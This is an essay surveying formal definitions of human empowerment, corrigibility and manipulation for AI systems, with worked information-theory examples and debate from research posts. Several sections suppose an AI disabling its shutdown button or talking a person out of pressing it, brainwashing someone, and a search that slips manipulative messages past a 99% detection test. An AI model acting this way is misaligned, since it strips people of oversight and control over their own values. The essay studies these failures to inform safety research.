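# Formal definitions of human empowerment, agency and manipulation for AI systems

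## What a definition of manipulation has to separate

Researchers have tried to define empowerment, agency and manipulation with formulas or repeatable tests that show when an AI system leaves a person in charge of her own life and when it takes charge of her. Empowerment and agency, in the everyday sense, concern how much of what happens depends on her. Manipulation is influence on her beliefs or values that we regard as illegitimate. In many plans for safe AI, the system should increase people's empowerment and agency without manipulating them. Both goals face the same difficulty, because an AI that can talk to people can change what they want, and whether people are in control is usually judged by what they want. Researchers have proposed several kinds of definition, but none is generally accepted.

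Suppose a person wants to switch off an AI that has a task to finish. The AI can disable the shutdown button or talk her out of pressing it. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, uses these two cases to show how much the word "corrigible" has to cover. A corrigible AI lets people correct, redirect or shut it down, and helps them do so. An engineer can write a rule against disabling the button without much philosophy, and can check it by pressing the button. But that rule doesn't stop the AI from talking the person out of pressing it. Forbidding the AI to discuss its own shutdown wouldn't help either, because it may know something she would want to hear first, such as that stopping now will corrupt her files.

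Current AI systems can influence people effectively by talking to them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI changed people's opinions more than championship debaters and professional canvassers did, though its effect had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 when measured 5 to 10 months later.

### Policies, outcomes and counterfactuals

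The proposed definitions share a small vocabulary, and the shutdown example is enough to introduce it.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it may meet. The AI's policy might include "if she reaches for the button, argue". The *null policy* is to always do nothing. Each policy leads to a *probability distribution over outcomes*, which is a list of the possible outcomes and the chance of each, with the chances adding up to one. Suppose that under the null policy there is a 50% chance that the person shuts the AI down at noon and a 50% chance that the AI runs until evening.

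*Utility* is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. Suppose the AI's utility is 10 for running until evening and 2 for stopping at noon. Multiplying each utility by its probability and adding the results gives the expected utility, which for the null policy is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If persuasion cuts the chance of a shutdown to 10%, the expected utility rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. Disabling the button guarantees that the AI runs until evening, which gives an expected utility of 10, so an AI that maximises expected utility disables the button. If a rule forbids that, the best remaining policy is persuasion, whether or not the AI values deceit for its own sake.

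A *causal diagram* shows the parts of a situation as points, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here arrows run from the person's beliefs and from her values to her decision, and from her decision to the shutdown. Disabling the button removes the last arrow. Persuasion leaves every arrow in place and changes her beliefs or her values.

A *counterfactual* is what would have happened if something had been different. For example, we might ask whether she would have pressed the button if the AI had kept quiet. To answer from the diagram, we replace the AI's policy with the null policy, hold fixed everything that does not depend on the AI's policy, and recompute the rest. Several definitions use the result as a *baseline* and measure the AI's influence by how far actual events differ from it.

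### Values and plans

Persuasion can act on a person's *values*, which are how she ranks outcomes for their own sake, or on her *plans*, which are the steps she picks because of where she believes they lead. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives an example in which news changes someone's plan but not his desire for chocolate. He has pocketed his car keys to drive to the supermarket for chocolate when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate there, so he puts the keys back and orders a chocolate pizza.

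Expected utility calculations represent values as utilities and beliefs as probabilities, so one can change without the other. Yudkowsky's other example is a man whose sister has pneumonia. He assigns a utility of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. He believes that she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and 0.3 without, so he gives her the drug because its expected utility is 0.9, compared with 0.3 for withholding it. If someone convinces him that the probabilities are the other way round, he will withhold the drug, even though his utilities haven't changed. True information can change a person's plans without harming their values, but so can a lie, so a definition of manipulation that protected only values would fail to rule out the lie.

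Byrnes and Max Harms, who has written at length on corrigibility, argued over this distinction in the comments to Byrnes's post. Harms had offered a stopgap that he thought poor, which was to penalise the AI for any difference between a person's values and what those values would have been if the AI had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even plain true information can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he meant values, not the sub-goals people form in pursuing them. Under his stopgap, the AI may tell him that the store is closed, but may not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him harrowing stories about their suffering. Byrnes said he had considered only two rules, one against changing what a person is trying to do right now and one against changing what they would want after endless ideal reflection. Harms placed his own rule between these, and gave the example of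 taking a detour on a drive home because an accident had closed the road, which didn't change how he judged outcomes. Byrnes then edited his post to say that his objection was perhaps an overstatement, but he kept a second reservation, that he has no idea how to instil such an abstract distinction in the brain-like AI he works on.

Harms was right that a rule about values need not stop an AI from reporting that a shop is closed, but his pig stories are harder to classify. Someone who already cares about suffering and learns from them how much pigs suffer has corrected a belief, while someone who comes away giving a pig's pain more weight than before has changed a value. One story can do both to the same listener at once, and Harms agreed that a string of facts might warp his values. Yudkowsky doubts that the brain marks the difference. In his view, people feel "we should ban guns" and "we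 should save lives" as the same sort of conviction, and have to dig to find out which one rests on the other. The distinction is clear in theory, but any definition that relies on it needs to explain how an AI would find it in an actual person.

### Six test cases

*Counsel*, the opposite of manipulation, is influence that we regard as legitimate. Byrnes observes that people tend to say "counsel" when they like an interaction and "manipulation" when they don't. A definition should give us a better basis for classifying particular cases, and six cases illustrate most of the difficulties.

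In *the closed shop*, a person is about to walk to a shop, the AI truthfully tells her that it has shut, and she stays at home. Nearly everyone would call this counsel. A definition that flags it is useless, since most of the helpful things an assistant can say also influence people by giving them true information. People start to disagree when the AI chooses which truths to tell. Suppose it doesn't mention that another branch is open round the corner, because her staying at home serves its own goals. Her beliefs are more accurate than before, but the AI has still steered her. One commenter on Byrnes's post cited such selective truths as a reason not to judge influence by the accuracy of the beliefs it produces. Listeners can't be relied on much to resist outright falsehoods either. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion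 as accurate ones.

In *the philosophy lesson*, a person asks the AI to teach her philosophy, and over some months the teaching shifts what she cares about. She asked for it, and people who take up philosophy generally hope it will change them, so most would want a definition to allow it. Some readers of Byrnes's post thought that consent is what turns influence into guidance or therapy. Another replied that plenty of people agree to therapy or coaching and later feel manipulated by it, because consent given in advance is only a forecast that one will like the result. The AI also chooses the reading list, and two honest courses with the same texts in a different order could leave her with different values. She didn't agree to either outcome in particular.

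In *the paperclip conversion*, the AI brainwashes someone into sincerely wanting as many paperclips as possible. People agree that this is extreme manipulation. The case is useful because she still shows many signs of being in control. She has a goal, makes clever plans that succeed, and is glad of her new purpose. Byrnes notes that one has to judge such a change beforehand, since successful brainwashing leaves its victim pleased. People disagree more when the AI uses honest conversation instead of brainwashing. One commenter held that if a truthful, correctable AI talks a person into wanting a universe filled with hedonium (matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible), then she evidently likes that future a lot. Another thought that an AI with a goal of its own could lead him, by steps he would accept one at a time, to an outcome that he now regards as the product of severe manipulation.

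In *the servants who ignore orders*, nobody's mind changes. A queen's servants read her wishes from her face and bring her favourite dish whatever she orders, so she has no say in what she eats. Most people would want a measure of her power to reflect that loss, even though she always gets what she wants. Someone who cares only about results will see nothing wrong, and will point out that a queen who forgets her allergy is better off if her servants ignore her order. Someone who cares about control will reply that she can no longer correct the servants when they misread her. The servants may still be manipulating her a little if they let her go on believing that her orders work.

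In *the outside persuader*, a third party, such as a cult recruiter, is trying to change a person's values, and the AI could shield her. Surely it may help, at least if she asks. Yet a definition that counts every departure from the null policy as manipulation also counts this help as manipulation, because without the AI she would have adopted the cult's values. People disagree more about help she has not asked for. An AI that quietly screens out the recruiter's messages can, on the same grounds, screen out those of a friend with strong political opinions. The AI needs some way to tell which of them is the manipulator, which is what the definition was supposed to provide.

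The last case is *the unwelcome warning*. An AI has learned something true, important and surprising, perhaps that a person's own project is dangerous, and it has to get her to understand it. Byrnes wants future AI to act like a disagreeable nerd, who notices where people are confused and works out how to correct them. Most people would want to be given the warning and to understand it. But an AI that plans its explanation around her confusions is trying to change her beliefs, and her desires will change with them, so a ban on trying to change people's beliefs or desires would forbid what Byrnes thinks we most need. One reader pointed out that a well-meaning conspiracy theorist fits the same description as the nerd and cannot tell from the inside which of the two he is. The same reader thought that it should matter whether the listener wants to hear the warning, and that high stakes excuse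 more insistence. Others may reject that excuse, since zealots also believe the stakes are high.

Simple rules fail on one case or another. "Never change a person's values" correctly forbids the paperclip conversion but also forbids the philosophy lesson, which is acceptable. "Give people what they want" allows what the queen's servants do, and it also counts the conversion as acceptable once it is complete.

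### Measurement, constraint, objective

How good a definition of manipulation has to be depends on its use. An auditor can use it for *measurement*, applying it to a sample of conversations and reporting how often the AI manipulated someone. When it is used as a *constraint*, it rules out certain actions, and the AI pursues some other goal with those that remain. When it is used as a *training objective*, it provides the score that training increases, so the AI learns whatever behaviour scores best.

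A test that catches 99% of manipulative messages is excellent for an auditor, but it can fail as a constraint on an AI that searches for the message most likely to keep a person from pressing the button. If the AI searches through 10,000 manipulative messages along with all the honest ones, the test blocks 9,900 of the manipulative messages and lets 100 through. If the best of those 100 works better than the best honest argument, the search will return it every time, despite the test's 99% catch rate. An objective faces the same pressure more directly, because training rewards the AI for exploiting any gap between the formula and what its designers meant.

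This is why Byrnes asks for what the researcher John Wentworth calls a "True Name", a definition exact enough to hold up even under pressure from a powerful optimiser. It would have to withstand specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of a goal but defeats its purpose, and an ontological crisis, in which the AI's picture of the world changes so much that the terms of its goal no longer refer to anything. Byrnes has in mind an AI that wants a universe of hedonium and also wants to respect social norms. It never breaks a norm, but over the years it nudges the norms towards hedonium, so the constraint changes along with the people it was meant to protect. He has come to doubt that manipulation has a True Name.

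Some of his readers think he asks for too much. One agreed that no sharp line exists and proposed letting people draw it case by case. The AI would be told not to do anything the user would consider manipulative, and to report anything doubtful. This seems sensible for measurement, and it may be enough for an AI whose strongest goal is to follow instructions. But another reader pointed out that an AI with a strong goal of its own would be optimising against both the person and the manipulation test, and one way to pass the test is to make sure the person never asks a question that would expose the manipulation.

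## Empowerment as the information a person's actions carry

Measuring how much difference a person's actions can make is one way to protect her control without first deciding what is good for her. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed such a measure for animals and robots with no particular task. They noticed that sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person in much the same way, by giving each more options.

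Klyubin and colleagues measure an agent's options using information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for sending messages over unreliable lines. They treat a sequence of actions as the message and what the agent senses afterwards as the signal received. A person's *empowerment* is then the most information that her actions can carry into later states of the world. Counting her available actions would be a poor measure of her options, since several actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions.

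### Switches and grids

Information theory measures uncertainty in *bits*. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Eight equally likely outcomes have three, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. The general formula for uncertainty, or *entropy*, is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the probability p of each outcome. The *mutual information* between an action A and a later state S is how much our uncertainty about the state falls when we learn the action:

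I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains once we know the action.

Suppose a light switch fails 10% of the time, leaving the light in the opposite state to the one the person chose. If she chooses "on" and "off" equally often, the light is on half the time, so H(S) is one bit. Once we know her choice, we are 90% sure of the result, and the remaining uncertainty under the formula is about 0.47 bits. Her choice therefore carries about 0.53 bits. It would carry one bit if the switch never failed, and none if the switch failed half the time, because the light would then not depend on her choice.

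The result also depends on how often she chooses each position. If she likes light and chooses "on" 90% of the time, the light is on 82% of the time, H(S) falls to about 0.68 bits, and her choices carry only about 0.21. *Channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any pattern of choices would give, which for this switch is 0.53 bits. Empowerment over n steps is the channel capacity from a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, to the state n steps later:

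Empowerment = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

where p(aⁿ) is the probability with which she picks each sequence.

When every action has only one possible result, knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the resulting state. Empowerment is then log₂ of the number of states a person can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the field. Suppose she stands on an open grid and at each step can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. Two steps allow 25 sequences, but many of them end in the same place, so she can reach only 13 cells. If she picked among the 25 sequences at random, her actions would carry about 3.5 bits, because five of the sequences lead back to where she started. If she picked so that all 13 cells were equally likely, her actions would carry the maximum, log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits.

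| Steps | Middle of an open grid | Corner | Locked cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cells, 2.3 bits | 3 cells, 1.6 bits | 1 cell, 0 bits |
| 2 | 13 cells, 3.7 bits | 6 cells, 2.6 bits | 1 cell, 0 bits |
| 10 | 221 cells, 7.8 bits | 66 cells, 6.0 bits | 1 cell, 0 bits |

The ranking is what we would hope for. Walls reduce her empowerment and a locked door removes it.

### Her values drop out

The maximum covers everything she could do, however unlikely she is to do it. Someone who always keeps the light on can still switch it off, but she would score zero bits on a measure of her actual behaviour. An AI that maximised such a measure would have a reason to make her behave at random.

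The drawback is that the formula leaves out her values. After the paperclip conversion she has the same hands, money and tools, so her empowerment is unchanged, although she will now use all of it for paperclips. An AI instructed only to preserve her empowerment therefore has no reason to avoid converting her. Heitzig and Potham (2025) remark in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that the behaviour that attains the maximum "has no natural interpretation". It is a way of testing what her actions can do, and nobody would actually behave that way.

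The philosophy lesson carries no penalty for the same reason, and this is the result most people want. In the outside persuader case, the AI has no reason to protect her from the cult unless the cult also takes her money or passport.

The definition does better with the servants who ignore orders. If the menu has eight dishes, the queen's orders carry three bits when the kitchen obeys them and none when it ignores them, even if she gets her favourite every night. But the servants read her face, and she may be able to fake wanting a particular dish. Her score therefore depends on what we count as an action, because including facial expressions brings it back to three bits.

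Under the basic definition, the AI doesn't increase the person's empowerment by giving her honest information. Telling her that the shop is closed, or that her project is dangerous, doesn't change what her actions would lead to, and the maximum already includes actions that she would take only if she knew. Salge and colleagues describe a version that depends on what she knows. Suppose a light switch is wired either normally or backwards, with equal probability, and she can't tell which. Whatever she presses, the light is equally likely to be on or off, so her empowerment is zero. If the AI tells her how the switch is wired, her empowerment rises to one bit.

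An AI that always tells her the opposite of the truth also gets one bit, because its reports still separate the two cases perfectly and the formula measures only whether different presses lead to different results given the report. Yet if she trusts the reports, she ends up in the dark every time she wants light. She would soon learn to reverse the advice about a light switch, but a warning about a dangerous project may come only once.

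### Horizons, sensors and trivial choices

The choice of how many steps to consider can reverse which of two people has more empowerment. A prisoner whose cell will open onto a wide plain in five minutes has less empowerment over the next two minutes than one confined for life to a small yard, but far more over the next day. An AI that considers only where a person could be at the end of a year has little reason to prevent her from being locked up for the first week. Klyubin and colleagues allow a variant that measures the whole path instead of only the endpoint. On the open grid, this gives 25 distinguishable paths in two steps, or 4.6 bits instead of 3.7, although the number of reachable cells is the same.

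The description of the state matters just as much. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if we look only at the page, but different results if we include what the reader feels. They resolve this by counting only what the agent can perceive. As *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) notes, pushing a box then adds nothing to a robot's empowerment if the robot can't sense the box's position.

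This convention is sensible for a robot, but it would allow an AI to deceive a person in its care. The AI could show her a convincing simulation that responds to her every command, leaving her perceived empowerment intact while her actions changed nothing outside the simulation. Measuring the world directly avoids this problem, but then we have to decide which parts of the world to include. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this decision explicit with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state the agent wants to control. Selecting those parts for a person requires deciding what matters to her, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

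Without a selection, trivial and important differences count equally. Choosing among eight wallpapers carries three bits, the same as choosing among eight careers. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of an animal in total darkness that can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. They note that empowerment would favour keeping both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

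*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a case where this leads an assistant to make a serious mistake. A person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. The assistant can either make the controls for her goals work, or block them and give her a board of seven toggles unrelated to any goal.

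With working controls, she can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, giving 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. With the board, she can flip one of seven toggles or none at each step, giving 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. An assistant that maximises her empowerment therefore gives her the board. Adding toggles or steps widens the gap without limit. According to the paper, Claude carried out its derivations, but anyone can check this one by counting.

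Including her goal in the formula helps only partly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider how much an observer could learn about her goal by watching what happens. By this measure the toggle board scores zero, as it should. But an interface with two goals scores 0.9 bits if it delivers the one she pursues 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. If someone swaps the wires so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, it still scores 0.9 bits, although she now never gets what she is after. Mutual information depends on whether different goals lead to different results, not on whether those results are the ones she wanted. For this reason some researchers, including Heitzig and Potham, instead count the goals a person can reach.

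Empowerment is also hard to compute. Ten steps on the grid allow nearly ten million sequences. If results are certain, we only need to count the cells that can be reached, but if they are uncertain, we have to find the best distribution over sequences. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with every sequence equally likely and repeatedly shifts probability towards those whose results differ most from the average result. Each round goes through every sequence. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute", even though its simulated agents had only a handful of moves. A person who types ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10⁴⁰ possible messages. Developers of assistants therefore train neural networks to estimate empowerment, and an AI that maximises the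 estimate may exploit its errors.

### Her say over the AI's policy

The researcher Alex Turner narrowed the question to how far a person can determine what the AI will do later. Turner (2021), in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, models the person and the AI as players in a game whose rules specify how their actions change the world and also how they change each other's policies. For instance, she may be able to type a new policy for the AI at a terminal. The AI's corrigibility is the channel capacity from her policy now, at time t, to the AI's policy at a later time n:

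Corrigibility = max over p(Π_human) of I(π_human at t; π_AI at n)

given the current state and the AI's current policy. Π_human is the set of policies that are "cognitively accessible" to her, meaning roughly that she could think of them and follow them.

Suppose an AI can end up in any of three rooms. If a person can install a policy of heading for any room she chooses, her empowerment over the AI's policy is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If every correction she makes sends the AI to the same room, her empowerment is zero. It is also zero if the AI has a fixed policy of copying her movements, because she cannot change that policy, even though her movements determine everything the AI does.

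This measure might detect the paperclip conversion, which plain empowerment misses, because it starts from her policy before the AI influences her. If the AI would turn her into a paperclip enthusiast whatever her original policy, and she would then program it to make paperclips, her original policy makes no difference to the AI's later one and the score is zero. But the maximum is over every policy in Π_human. If that set includes "ignore whatever the AI says and type in the policy I wanted", the score goes back up. The result therefore depends on whether a real person could follow such a policy while the AI was brainwashing her.

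Turner stipulates the difference between persuasion and manipulation in an example where a person and an AI choose whether to colour a room red or blue, and the AI has separate "persuade" and "manipulate" actions. Persuasion can overcome a half-hearted attempt to choose a colour but not a determined one, so it doesn't reduce the corrigibility score. Manipulation at strength x% has an x% chance of setting the colour whatever the person does, and of ignoring any correction she makes to the AI's policy. If she is choosing between two new policies and the AI manipulates at 30%, only 0.7 bits of her choice are transmitted.

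A commenter on the post objected that building manipulation into the rules of the game requires us to define manipulation first. That is easy in a toy example, but in the real world an AI would look for the nearest strategy that nobody had thought to label as manipulation. The objection seems right to me as a criticism of using the measure as a definition, because the formula can calculate how much manipulation reduces empowerment only after someone has specified which actions override a person.

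Turner's informal criterion is that a persuaded person still buys red shoes if she likes red and blue if she likes blue, while a manipulated person buys red regardless. This test is useful, but applying it means asking what she would have done with other goals, and the formula doesn't include her goals.

Other objections concern what an AI would do to raise the score. It could let her dictate its behaviour in situations that will never arise. A commenter called tailcalled pointed out that the maximum lets the AI respond only to policies that no one would choose. In tailcalled's example, an AI offers to do whatever she asks if she enters its eternal torture chamber. Another commenter imagined 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. A free choice among the bad ones carries about 166 bits, compared with about 100 for the good ones, so the AI scores better by offering her only bad policies.

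Turner replied that he was proposing a measurement, not a solution to corrigibility. In his post, he calls the quantity "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against". But even measuring it requires a model of which policies a person can follow under pressure, and nobody has such a model.

### Influence in the other direction

Empowerment runs from the agent to the world. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define *plasticity* as the influence that runs the other way, from what an agent observes to what it does. Ordinary mutual information won't do here, because it is symmetrical. If a person's actions match the AI's messages, she may be following the AI or the AI may be following her. Abel and colleagues use *directed information*, which goes through the interaction step by step and adds up how much her observations so far tell us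 about her next action, beyond what her earlier actions already told us. With O for observations and A for actions, the definition is:

Plasticity = max over environments of I(O → A)

Their main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment over it. The proof uses the symmetry between the two. An agent is a rule that turns a history into an action, and an environment is a rule that turns a history into an observation, so swapping actions and observations turns each into the other. The environment can also be another agent. For example, when Alice and Bob play poker, more chips give Alice more possible bets and so more ways to influence Bob, which raises his potential plasticity.

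Abel and colleagues wrote about agents in general, but if an AI's messages are what a person observes, her plasticity is the AI's empowerment over her. Her plasticity therefore limits how much the AI can manipulate her actions. If it is zero, nothing the AI writes can influence what she does. The same limit applies to helpful advice, so she would still walk to a closed shop after the AI told her it was closed.

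Below the ceiling, plasticity does not distinguish between kinds of influence. Suppose the AI reports the shop as open on half of all days and closed on the others, and she goes or stays home accordingly. Her plasticity is one bit per day whether the AI checks the opening hours or tosses a coin and presents the result as fact.

Plasticity is zero in any deterministic environment, where the history so far fixes the next observation. A cult recruiter who recites the same script to everyone therefore has no measured influence, even if the script always works, because the listener never hears anything else and her observations carry no information. To detect the script's effect, we have to compare it with something else she might have heard. Abel and colleagues suggest variants that measure influence on an agent's policy or internal state instead of its actions, and they expect a version built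 on beliefs or memories to avoid the problem. Such a variant might also detect a change in the listener's values before she acts on it, if we could identify those values among her internal states.

Abel and colleagues also prove that there is a tradeoff between empowerment and plasticity, because their sum over the same stretch of time cannot exceed a limit set by the number of steps and the number of possible actions and observations. Their example is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room a coin toss sets the light, so the mouse can learn about the coin but the lever does nothing. In the rightmost room the lever controls the light completely, and the mouse learns nothing from it.

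Making a person harder to influence does not necessarily give her more control. The limit only caps the sum of plasticity and empowerment, and someone who ignores all advice in a locked cell has neither. Because the limit applies to a single stretch of time, a person can favour plasticity at one time and empowerment at another, for example by listening to the AI in the morning and acting on her own judgement in the afternoon.

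## Carrying an AI's notion of its own empowerment over to people

A capable AI needs to know something about its own control over the world, meaning which actions are open to it, what they lead to and what could take them away. Some researchers hope to use that knowledge to help people. The AI would first learn to seek its own empowerment, and so learn what it is to have and lose control. Its designers would then make it maximise the same quantity for a person. If this worked, nobody would need to write down what people want or list all the ways they can lose control of their lives.

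### Three channels between a person and a robot

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed an early version in which the designers choose whose empowerment the robot maximises. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws require a robot to protect people from harm, obey them unless that would cause harm, and preserve itself unless that conflicts with the first two duties. A robot can follow these laws only if it understands words such as "harm", whose meaning lawyers still dispute. Salge and Polani matched each law with a channel capacity, the most information that one party's actions can carry into what that party or another later senses.

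| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose senses | Nearest law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | Protect people |
| Transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | Obey people |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Preserve itself |

A destroyed robot can't affect anything, so its empowerment is zero. A robot that maximises its own empowerment therefore avoids being destroyed, even without a separate penalty for breaking down. It may also keep away from people. In one simulation, a safety mechanism switched the robot off whenever it came close to a person, so it had little empowerment there. In a computer game, a companion character stayed out of the player's line of fire because its model treated every action by the player as equally likely, including shooting it. The character avoided the player less when its model assumed that the player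 would never choose to kill it.

Maximising the person's empowerment makes the robot more helpful. In another simulation, a laser barrier blocked the person's way but did not harm the robot. Her empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam so that she could pass, and low when it stood right beside her and obstructed her. Blocking the laser raised her empowerment only when she was near enough to walk through.

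Transfer empowerment gives the robot a reason to stay where a person can influence it and to respond reliably to that person's actions. It doesn't matter which response goes with which action, so a robot that always turns left when the person points right scores as well as one that turns right. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn a robot's responses and use them as a command language.

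The choice of senses matters more. The servants who ignore the queen's orders still hear them, so her words carry three bits to them whatever dishes they bring. Her score drops to zero only if we measure her effect on the dishes and leave out what the servants hear. In Salge and Polani's simulation, the robot sensed only its own position, so a robot that registered a command but ignored it would have scored zero.

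They advise against maximising the reverse channel, from the robot's actions to the person's senses, although maximising it also kept a game companion close to its player. Two parties can't both have full control of the same thing, so a robot that maximised this channel might take control away from the person. An AI that talks and maximises this channel would have a reason to increase its influence over the person.

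The three quantities can conflict. If human empowerment always came first, the robot would almost never attend to the other two, because it can nearly always find some tiny improvement in the first. Salge and Polani imagine a robot that can save every other robot on Earth by giving one person a scratch, which a strict ranking forbids. Adding the quantities as a weighted sum avoids this problem, but the weights are arbitrary. Salge and Polani conjecture that a robot would need only human empowerment if it looked far enough ahead. It would preserve itself so that it could protect the person later, and respond to the person because doing so increases what they can affect.

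They did not test the conjecture. Their simulations computed only a few steps ahead, and the designers supplied the model of how people move. The simulated people could move around but had no opinions for the robot to change, so the simulations could not test whether it would manipulate them.

### Helping someone whose goals are unknown

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argued for giving human-level or superhuman AI the same kind of goal, writing that safe AI "simply needs to empower us." Suppose an AI doesn't know whether a person wants to become a surgeon, sail round the world or found a monastery. Money, health, knowledge and friends would help with all three. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, meaning that agents with very different final goals need many of the same things first. The AI can therefore help the person without knowing which goal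 they have.

He thinks evolution produced the same shortcut. The evolutionary goal of a human life is to have children, but people have them about 30 years after their own birth, which is far too distant for an infant's brain to plan for. People instead evolved drives such as curiosity, play and a desire for status, which build up their options in the meantime.

In Cannell's design, a selfish AI predicts many possible futures, locates itself in each one, and passes its own state to a component that estimates empowerment. It then follows the plan with the highest estimate. An altruistic AI has the same world model, estimator and planner, but passes the person's state to the estimator instead. Cannell argues that anyone who denies this similarity must reject one of three claims: that goals converge on empowerment, that seeking approximate empowerment is useful to a capable AI, or that such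 an AI will model itself and others.

He also expects the AI to use its model of itself as its first model of people. A mind learns most of what it knows about minds from itself. Chess players, for example, predict an opponent's move by asking what they themselves would do in that position. The AI would then refine the model for each person as it gathered evidence.

Cannell acknowledges that selfish and altruistic AIs would both begin by gathering knowledge and resources, so people couldn't tell them apart by what they say or do. He would rely on testing them in sealed simulations and inspecting their internal workings.

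One commenter doubted that an AI would learn a sound concept of empowerment. The commenter has such a concept but has no idea how to spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle. Cannell replied that his proposal doesn't depend on the AI learning the concept. Designers would build in the empowerment formula as the AI's goal, and the AI would learn the model of the world to which the formula applies. This makes the proposal clearer, but someone has to write a formula that works for people as well as for agents in a maze.

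In the comments, Cannell puts the convergence claim into symbols. Let V(w) be how much a person values a state of the world w, and P(w) how much power she has in it. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much each day counts compared with the day before. His claim is that, as β approaches 1:

the plan that maximises Σ βᵗ P(wₜ) ≈ the plan that maximises Σ βᵗ V(wₜ)

With a daily β of 0.99, an outcome a year away counts for about 3% as much as the same outcome today, so there is little reason to spend the year preparing for it. With a β of 0.999, it counts for 69% as much, and preparing starts to be worthwhile. The claim is that if people are patient enough, then for a wide range of values, their best plan for getting what they want is nearly the same as their best plan for gaining power.

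The evidence for these premises is uneven. Simulated agents that seek their own empowerment learn to use keys, avoid lava and escape predators, but Cannell notes that their worlds are simple and that the designers often tell them how those worlds work. Early experiments in which one agent increases another's options, for example by opening a door, are similarly small in scale. Cannell cites existing theorems in support of the formula but doesn't derive it from them, and the formula requires only that some suitable measure of power exist. Channel capacity isn't always suitable, since the board of useless toggles scored 9 bits but served none of the person's goals.

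Even with a better measure, people's plans agree only while they are gathering resources. The surgeon and the monk both save money, but they spend it differently. Cannell thinks the values furthest from empowerment are also the most likely to change as humanity changes. The commenter who brought up the turtle objected that these values determine whether the future holds a flourishing society or paperclips, so people care a great deal about how they change.

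An AI that maximised only a person's future options would also never favour her using them up. One commenter gave the examples of a tourist who boards a deep-sea submarine and a protester who has herself tied to a tree, both of whom want to give up options for a while. Cannell accepted that pure empowerment always favours saving over spending on a good meal, and proposed adding a model of people's short-term values, which is why his title includes the word "almost". The AI would then have to learn some human values, although he expects short-term ones to be much easier to model.

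JenniferRM, another commenter on Cannell's post, asked what the AI would do if she decided to end her life after living contentedly for 500 years. Cannell answered that an AI devoted solely to her empowerment would not want her to, and later argued that any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide. JenniferRM replied that if she has to overpower or negotiate with the AI to get something she might validly want, the approach has failed.

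### Unplugged wires and lucky passwords

The empowerment formula treats an agent as something outside the world that can send any sequence of actions into it. Cannell calls the resulting problems "Cartesian objections", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. A real agent is a physical object, and someone can unplug the wire that carries its commands. It also can't compute every sequence it could physically produce. Anyone with a keyboard could, in principle, type the characters that unlock billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The formula includes that money in their empowerment, although they have no way of finding the characters.

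His remedy is a realistic self-model, so that the AI counts only states it could plausibly reach. He doesn't think the details matter much for safety, because any powerful AI will have to solve these problems for its own sake, and an altruistic AI can use the same solution. He thinks a bad approximation would hamper a selfish AI as much as an altruistic one.

An AI might become very good at judging its own control and remain poor at judging a person's. If it overestimates its own control, its plans fail and it can learn from the failure. If it overestimates a person's control, her plans fail, but the AI's score stays high because it comes from the AI's own estimate. Someone would have to notice her difficulty and correct that estimate.

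Byrnes thought Cannell was admitting in the Cartesian passage that people's desires can be manipulated, and then dismissing the problem. Cannell answered that the passage concerns only the mathematical definition of empowerment. His original text supports him, since it discusses wires, mirrors and passwords and never mentions persuasion. But this means his solution to the Cartesian problems was never meant to deal with manipulation.

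### Brainwashed on Monday

The commenter with the turtle also asked how the formula would distinguish between two plans that both leave a person more powerful, though only the first is acceptable. In the first plan, the AI gathers resources on Monday and on Tuesday gives them to her for the rest of her life. In the second, it spends Monday brainwashing her to want more power, and from Tuesday onwards she gathers more resources herself.

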